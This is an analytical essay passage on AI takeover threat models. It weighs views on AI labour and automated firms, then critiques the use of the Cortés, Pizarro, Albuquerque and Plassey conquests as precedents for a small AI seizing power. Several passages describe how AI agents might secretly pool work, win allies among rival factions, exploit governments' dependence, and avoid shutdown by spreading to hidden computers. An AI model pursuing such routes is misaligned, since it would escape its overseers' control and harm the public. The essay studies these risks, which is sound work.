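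The national figures are much less reliable than the individual ones. Researchers dispute their quality because many of the national averages come from small or unrepresentative samples, and the compilers filled some gaps with figures from neighbouring countries. Good schools and good health also raise test scores, so wealth may cause high scores as well as result from them. And individual luck partly cancels out in a national average, which can make the correlation between averages stronger even if nobody gains from living among clever people. But Patel's distinction does not depend on these data, since Trevithick's engine was plainly worth far more to Britain than to Trevithick himself.

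A single AI system could end up like Trevithick, with its owner or the public benefiting from its work. Many AI systems would not automatically resemble Britain, whose engineers lived under one government that could tax the wealth they created and spend it on a navy. A million copies working for thousands of different customers share no comparable institution.

An automated firm combines many copies of an AI under one management, and has money, contracts and a legal identity. Patel expects such firms to win through ordinary competition. An automated firm could copy its best worker into every suitable job and keep all the copies working through the night, whereas a company with one outstanding engineer can't put her in every department.

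Automated firms would not need a large edge. Suppose they have 1% of a market, and the ratio of their sales to their rivals' sales rises by 20% a year. They would reach half the market in about 25 years, or in less than seven if the ratio doubled every year. This is a version of Grace's gradual route, and the objection about lone geniuses does not apply to it.

But rivals could buy the same models and automate too during those 25 years, so the advantage would shrink. Most surviving firms would probably end up using a lot of AI, rather than one firm owning everything. Shareholders would still own the firms, and courts could still enforce the law against them. Competition could therefore shift a lot of work to AI while leaving power with people, unless the owners came to depend on systems they could no longer supervise or replace.

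### Whose goals the labour serves

Copies of the same model do not necessarily work toward the same outcome. If a system's goal is to fill the world with paperclips, all its copies can work on that project together, but if its goal is to have as much money as possible for itself, each copy has a reason to compete with the others. Developers also give copies different instructions and can assign some to monitor the rest. A group of copies is as united as MIRI's villages of Einsteins only if they share a goal that they put ahead of those instructions.

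Grace treats the amount of AI labour as an open question. It matters how much thinking AI systems do in total, how much of it is highly intelligent and directed at a goal, how much serves the systems' own goals instead of the ones people intended, and how much of that goes towards gaining power. She thinks AI systems probably could not take over the world if together they were only slightly more capable than von Neumann, but probably could if they were as capable as a million modern civilisations.

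In Li and Bye's lower estimate, agents work as many hours as 140 million people. If one hour in a thousand served the agents' own aims, that would equal the working hours of 140,000 people, more than the Manhattan Project employed. One hour in a million would equal the working hours of 140 people. Nobody knows the true share, and it could be zero.

Grace describes a reassuring possibility in which AI does only a tiny part of the world's thinking for a long time. People would then gain experience with small attempts to seize power before they faced large ones. The growth in hardware makes such a long period less likely, though its length also depends on how good the agents' work is.

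Hidden labour would also be harder to use than the Manhattan Project's. The project's managers could assign people to tasks openly and order whatever materials they needed. Agents with a secret aim would have to find each other across many firms, combine small amounts of work and obtain resources, all without being noticed. People could also use other agents to look for them.

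## Small groups that gained great power

Small groups have sometimes defeated opponents who had far more people, money and weapons. This suggests that an AI system might not have to be stronger than the rest of the world combined to take control. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, makes this reply to the objection using three European conquests of the early sixteenth century. He concludes that a takeover by a small AI "in mildly favorable circumstances" is less implausible than people sometimes think.

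Kokotajlo, who wrote the essay for AI Impacts, warns that he is not a historian, that he had not studied the cases in detail, and that they prove nothing about AI even if they are suggestive. In a follow-up post, *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, he says he had read only Wikipedia articles. He then read several history books and decided that his original claims were correct.

### Three conquests

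In April 1519 the Spaniard Hernán Cortés landed in what is now Mexico with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He meant to conquer the Aztec empire, which had several million people. Its island capital, Tenochtitlan, had more than 200,000. On the way to the capital he fought some local peoples and allied with others who resented Aztec rule. The emperor, Moctezuma, received him in the city, and Cortés took him hostage and ruled through him.

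Cortés had no permission for his expedition, and in 1520 a Spanish force twice the size of his own landed to arrest him. He marched to the coast, defeated the force and added the survivors to his army. Meanwhile, Tenochtitlan began to rebel. Moctezuma died, and the Spaniards fought their way out at night with heavy losses. They took shelter in Tlaxcala, an enemy of the Aztecs, while smallpox spread through the region. In May 1521 Cortés began the final assault with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 indigenous warriors, and the city fell that summer.

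Francisco Pizarro reached the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during an epidemic and a civil war. The emperor, Atahualpa, had just defeated his brother and agreed to meet Pizarro, who said he came in peace. Pizarro ambushed him, killed his attendants and held him captive for months, giving orders through him. He then killed Atahualpa, allied with some of the Inca generals and took the capital, Cuzco. Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had made a puppet ruler, later escaped and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he could not retake Cuzco. The Spaniards also fought a civil war among themselves and did not fully control the region until 1572.

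In 1506, Afonso de Albuquerque helped the king of Portugal plan an attack on Indian Ocean trade. Portugal would seize the main ports and keep everyone else from trading there. Albuquerque usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, and he fought much richer states, some of which had more cannons than he did. Local allies were crucial, as in the other two cases, but he had no help from an epidemic or a civil war.

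### Technology, cunning and experience

Kokotajlo infers that a small force with only moderately better technology and strategy can occasionally conquer a large region quickly, even if it has a tiny fraction of the world's resources, knows little about the region and quarrels within its own ranks. Steel armour, horses and gunpowder were new to the Aztecs and Incas, but armoured men could still die and gunpowder ran out.

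To show that equipment was not enough, Kokotajlo imagines Cortés giving all his weapons to 500 local warriors, training them and going home. They would know the country far better than Cortés did, yet Kokotajlo doubts that they would have conquered Mexico. He thinks they would have lacked skill at strategy and diplomacy, such as knowing when to break a promise and how to win allies. He attributes the conquerors' skill to experience, because one small region is unlikely to have produced so many brilliant commanders at one time. The Portuguese had spent a century taking ports around Africa, and the Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands.

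His later reading supported this in the case of Peru. Pizarro had interviewed Cortés beforehand, while the Incas knew nothing of what had happened to the Aztecs. The Incas let Pizarro past their defences, walked unarmed into his ambush, and obeyed their captive emperor while the Spaniards stalled.

Kokotajlo thinks an AI system would not need miraculous inventions either. Better software for military drones, hacking, intelligence analysis and propaganda might be enough, if the system outmatched its opponents in cunning as much as the conquerors outmatched theirs. He imagines a war between two groups of people in which the group with AI advisers wins. By the end, the advisers are the real rulers, because enough people obey them to put down anyone who does not.

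### Allies and ships

Historians have objected to the way people usually tell these stories. Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, reviews eight books on the conquests and calls it misleading to ask how a small group of Spaniards defeated huge empires. The books examine how people of many origins came to fight together, each for their own reasons. Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, also rejects the idea that a few Spaniards brought down great empires with stunning speed. By Kokotajlo's own figures, only about one in 80 to one in 200 attackers at Tenochtitlan was Spanish.

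Carballo (2021) argues in *Native conquistadors* that the Spaniards could not have defeated the Aztecs without indigenous allies. The most important were the Tlaxcalans, who had resisted the Aztecs for decades and supplied food, shelter, knowledge of the country and tens of thousands of experienced warriors. According to Carballo, the Tlaxcalans did not foresee that Spain would try to rule directly, because a victorious city in the region usually collected tribute and left its subjects' politics and religion alone.

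This doesn't refute Kokotajlo, who lists local allies among the reasons for all three successes, but it weakens his explanation, because an alliance is evidence of cunning only if the Spaniards brought it about. As Dyck notes, Restall now thinks the term "native allies" gives the Spaniards too central a role, since many local leaders made the alliances themselves. On that view, Tlaxcala allied with Cortés to win its own war.

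The historian Camilla Townsend gives technology a larger role than Kokotajlo does. In *Burying the White Gods* (2003), she argues that Cortés came close to disaster more than once, but that his expedition or a later one was bound to defeat the Aztecs. Spanish armour stopped most arrows, and on open ground three horsemen could rout an enemy that had been winning. In the campaign before the siege, Cortés fought for weeks without losing a man. His soldiers also burned villages that resisted, so people joined him partly to survive.

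Townsend considers ships more important than any weapon, because they could bring endless reinforcements. Seven ships arrived with men and supplies in mid-1520, and three more came in early 1521. When Cortés counted his troops that April, he had just over 900. He had landed with about 500, so at least 400 of them had come later, even if all the original men had survived. In fact, between 400 and 600 Spaniards had died in the retreat from Tenochtitlan.

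Many of Cortés's allies deserted after the Aztecs captured and sacrificed some 40 Spaniards during the siege. In Cortés's account, the allies returned just after another ship had brought powder and crossbows. They were evidently judging the strength of the society behind Cortés as well as that of the men he had with him. Kokotajlo says that the conquerors succeeded largely without support from home, though he acknowledges that they received some reinforcements. In Mexico, the Spaniards depended on their connection to the sea more than this suggests.

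### Smallpox and the timing of events in Mexico

The most common objection to Kokotajlo's argument is that disease helped cause the conquests. An American history textbook published by Macmillan describes European viruses as even more powerful weapons than guns. According to ICT, a Native American news outlet, Restall attributes the Aztec defeat to disease, political rivalries and Spanish steel. If smallpox was the main cause, the conquests are weak evidence of what a small advantage in technology or strategy can achieve.

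Kokotajlo at first accepted part of this criticism and added that small forces can win "in times of chaos & disruption, at least". He withdrew that qualification after reading more history. In replies on the Effective Altruism Forum, he points out that smallpox killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies, and that the defenders of Tenochtitlan still had a huge army at the end. The epidemic also started only after Cortés had entered the city. Disease played no part in Albuquerque's success.

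In his follow-up post, Kokotajlo gives Cortés more than a 10% chance of winning without the disease, partly because he thinks Cortés had already ruled Mexico for several months before it arrived. But the evidence for those months of rule comes mainly from Cortés, which weakens the argument. Cortés had a legal reason to claim that he ruled so early. The king of Spain could annex only lands that submitted voluntarily or that he won in a just war, so Cortés needed Moctezuma to have submitted before the Aztecs rebelled. Townsend thinks Cortés was a guest in the city until about April 1520 and seized Moctezuma only when the rival Spanish army landed.

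Kokotajlo tested his views mainly against William Prescott's 1,400-page nineteenth-century history of both conquests. Dyck wants historians to escape Prescott's influence. Prescott may be right about many events, but he treats a few bold Europeans as the main actors, which is the assumption Kokotajlo needed to test.

The disease helped differently in Peru. Kokotajlo confirmed through reading that it reduced the number of Inca troops and started the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Civil wars also break out without epidemics, so a small force could find a similar opening elsewhere. But the qualification about chaos and disruption seems right for Peru, and Kokotajlo should have kept it.

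Albuquerque is the best evidence that a small force can win without the help of disease, but his success was more limited than that of the other two. He wanted ports, which he could supply and defend from the sea, and left the large inland states in place. Portugal was strongest at sea. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, the Portuguese were generally superior in naval fighting, and their expeditions usually included at least as many local troops as Portuguese ones.

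Kokotajlo writes that Albuquerque had completed his plan by 1513, which overstates his success. Encyclopaedia Iranica records that Albuquerque attacked Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, in 1507 and 1508 and failed both times. He failed at Calicut in January 1510, according to WEHD's *Alphonso d'Albuquerque*, then captured Goa, abandoned it in August and retook it in November with reinforcements. He captured Malacca the next year. In March 1513 he attacked Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, with 1,700 Portuguese and 800 Indian troops, but the defenders drove him off, according to Wikipedia's *Siege of Aden (1513)*. He did not take control of Hormuz until he returned in 1515. Four of these eight attacks failed, and after a fifth, the first capture of Goa, he could not hold the town. He succeeded partly because failure rarely destroyed his force, so he could try again.

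### How a company gained Bengal

The East India Company, a British trading firm, won a much larger prize by making a deal with people on the other side. At Plassey on 23 June 1757, its commander, Robert Clive, had about 3,000 soldiers, some 2,100 of them Indian. The National Army Museum's *Battle of Plassey* says that Siraj-ud-Daulah, the ruler of Bengal, had around 50,000 men and 50 field guns, while Clive had ten guns and two small howitzers.

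During the battle, rain put Siraj-ud-Daulah's artillery out of action, while Clive's gunners kept their powder dry under tarpaulins. More importantly, Mir Jafar, who commanded Siraj-ud-Daulah's cavalry, chose not to fight. Clive and the Jagat Seths, a family of Bengali bankers who feared that Siraj-ud-Daulah would seize their wealth, had secretly offered Mir Jafar the throne. Only 22 of Clive's men were killed.

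UCLA's *Battle of Plassey* concludes that the outcome was decided long before the armies met, and that bribes led most of the ruler's soldiers to give up or change sides. The LSE Review of Books' *Book Review* (2020), on William Dalrymple's history of the company, gives more weight to Mir Jafar's betrayal than to European military technology. The Lowy Institute's *Original corporate raiders* reports that Dalrymple calls Plassey a "palace coup" and that Bengali bankers paid the company more than £4 million. A rich faction inside Bengal therefore paid the company to intervene, so the company did not have to buy the province with its own money.

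Mir Jafar became ruler but had little power, and in 1765 the company gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes, which it used to pay for a larger army. Open's *The First Predator* reports that the company effectively ruled almost all of India south of Delhi from a small office in London within 47 years of its first serious conquests. Its rise was not inevitable. The Lowy Institute notes that Indian forces wiped out one of its regiments in 1780, and that an alliance of three Indian powers could have defeated it completely if they had stayed together.

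Plassey complicates the point that most power rests on recognition by other people. The company needed cooperation only from the bankers, a general and enough soldiers, and the rest of Bengal had no say. An AI system could similarly gain authority from one faction that hoped to use it against another, even if everyone else strongly objected.

### The expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo denies that he chose his cases unfairly, because three men from one small region conquered parts of three continents within a few decades. He adds that he had not heard of Albuquerque on the morning he began writing. He needed a third example, predicted that one would exist, and found it. This is some evidence that Cortés and Pizarro were not unique, but a search for successful conquerors does not show how many others tried something similar and failed.

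The king gave Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force sent to arrest Cortés, the right to settle and rule a huge territory from Florida to the Pacific, but his expedition failed. According to Texas A&M International University, he left Spain in June 1527 with five ships and 600 men, and lost many of them to storms, desertion and disease in the Caribbean. About 300 went on to Florida. In November 1528 the last 80 washed ashore near Galveston, Texas, where local people enslaved them, according to Central New Mexico Community College's *The Conquest of Tenochtitlàn*. The American Scholar's *A Long Walk in the New World* reports that only four of the 300 survived.

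Pedro de Alvarado failed despite having the experience that Kokotajlo considers decisive. He had been one of Cortés's captains in Mexico and then conquered much of Guatemala. In 1534 he led an expedition to seize the northern part of the Inca empire. Dyck's review describes a disastrous crossing of the snow-covered Andes, after which Alvarado discovered that another Spaniard, Diego de Almagro, had got there first and founded a city. Alvarado's steel and horses gave him no advantage over Almagro, who also had them. He negotiated with Almagro and went home.

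| Expedition | European soldiers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Albuquerque at Aden, 1513 | 1,700 | Driven off |
| Cortés in Mexico, 1519–1521 | About 500 at first, 1,000 at the end | Captured Tenochtitlan |
| Narváez in Florida, 1528 | 300 | Four survivors |
| Pizarro in Peru, 1532 | 168 | Captured the Inca emperor |
| Clive at Plassey, 1757 | About 800 | Gained control of Bengal |

Pizarro's force, the smallest in the table, won one of the largest prizes, while Narváez had almost twice as many men and lost nearly all of them. Pizarro found a centralised empire in the middle of a civil war, where capturing one man paralysed the state. Narváez found no such empire. Lecture notes from the University of Warwick list centralised indigenous government among the possible reasons for Spanish success. A critic replying to *Predictions questions about conquistadors* similarly argues that the Maya resisted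 better than the Aztecs because they were more fragmented. The critic adds that the Portuguese achieved nothing of note in Japan and even less in China.

To estimate how often small groups succeed, a historian would list every comparable expedition from a given period before looking at how each one ended. The list would include each group's size, weapons, experience and allies, as well as any epidemic or civil war among its opponents. The historian would also define success in advance, for example as holding the territory for 20 years. Three successes would be a rate of 30% if ten expeditions had set out, but only 1% if 300 had. Comparing expeditions that differed in only one respect, such as the commander's experience, would help show whether it affected the outcome.

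Kokotajlo claims only that such conquests are "occasionally possible", and one real case is enough to show that. The missing failures matter for two further claims, that a small advantage makes victory likely and that cunning explains the victories. His three cases don't support either claim very well.

### Where the conquerors' advantage came from

Nobody has measured how intelligent the conquerors were, and none of these cases suggests that they were geniuses. Kokotajlo doubts that exceptional talent explains their success. They owed their ships and steel to accumulated knowledge, and their tactics to earlier expeditions. Townsend argues that a people's technology does not indicate their intelligence. She attributes the technological gap to farming, which spread earlier in Eurasia because the wild plants there were better suited to it.

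To apply the cases to AI, Kokotajlo suggests that "perhaps an intelligence advantage would give it the same benefits as an experience advantage". This is the weakest step in his argument. Intelligence could replace some kinds of experience, since a clever enough adviser might have warned Atahualpa against meeting armed strangers without a guard. But the Incas also lacked news from Mexico, which they could not have worked out by thinking harder. An AI system would have read about Cortés and Pizarro, but many of the people it would face have read about them too.

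Kokotajlo adds that if the conquerors had no advantage in cunning, his conclusion is even stronger, because they won with less. That is correct if the conclusion is that small groups can win. But it would make the conquests worse evidence that intelligence brings power, since technology, disease and local divisions would fully explain the victories. The cases are therefore a good answer to the claim that a weak starting position rules out a takeover, but only indirect evidence about intelligence.

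### What an AI system would share with them

An AI system would face divided opponents, as Cortés and Clive did. Governments and companies compete with one another, and some might accept help from a system they did not fully trust. They could also misjudge what it would do after winning, as the Tlaxcalans misjudged Spain. These divisions also offer some protection, because the world has no single emperor whose capture would give a system control of everything.

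Governments may also face Moctezuma's difficulty with AI. Townsend thinks Moctezuma kept his army back near the capital because even a victory with heavy losses would have made the Aztecs look weak and encouraged their subjects to revolt. A government that relied on AI for its economy or defence might hesitate to shut down a dangerous system, because doing so would harm the economy or defence while the danger was still uncertain.

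Waiting to resist a takeover is dangerous because control can become irreversible long before its worst effects appear. Kokotajlo's critic argues that Cortés and Pizarro did not really conquer the regions they invaded, since Spain did not control most of the people there until much later. Kokotajlo replies that the important moment is the last one when the local population could still have driven the invaders out. By that standard, a slow takeover could still succeed.

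An AI system would lack several of the conquerors' other advantages. The Aztecs captured Spanish crossbows and a cannon but didn't have the training or ammunition to use them well, so they sank the cannon in a lake. People, by contrast, already have their own AI tools, just as Almagro had soldiers like Alvarado's. People would also have known about AI for years before any attack, whereas the Aztecs had no name for the Spaniards.

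Supplies would be a further problem. A reader of Kokotajlo's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested that conquests by small groups have become rare because armies once lived off the land, while modern ones need fuel, ammunition and spare parts from home. Software has an even longer supply chain, which includes chips, electricity and people to repair the machines. The Aztecs could not reach Spain to stop the ships from leaving, but people can enter a data centre or cut its power, unless another government protects it or the system has spread to computers they cannot find.
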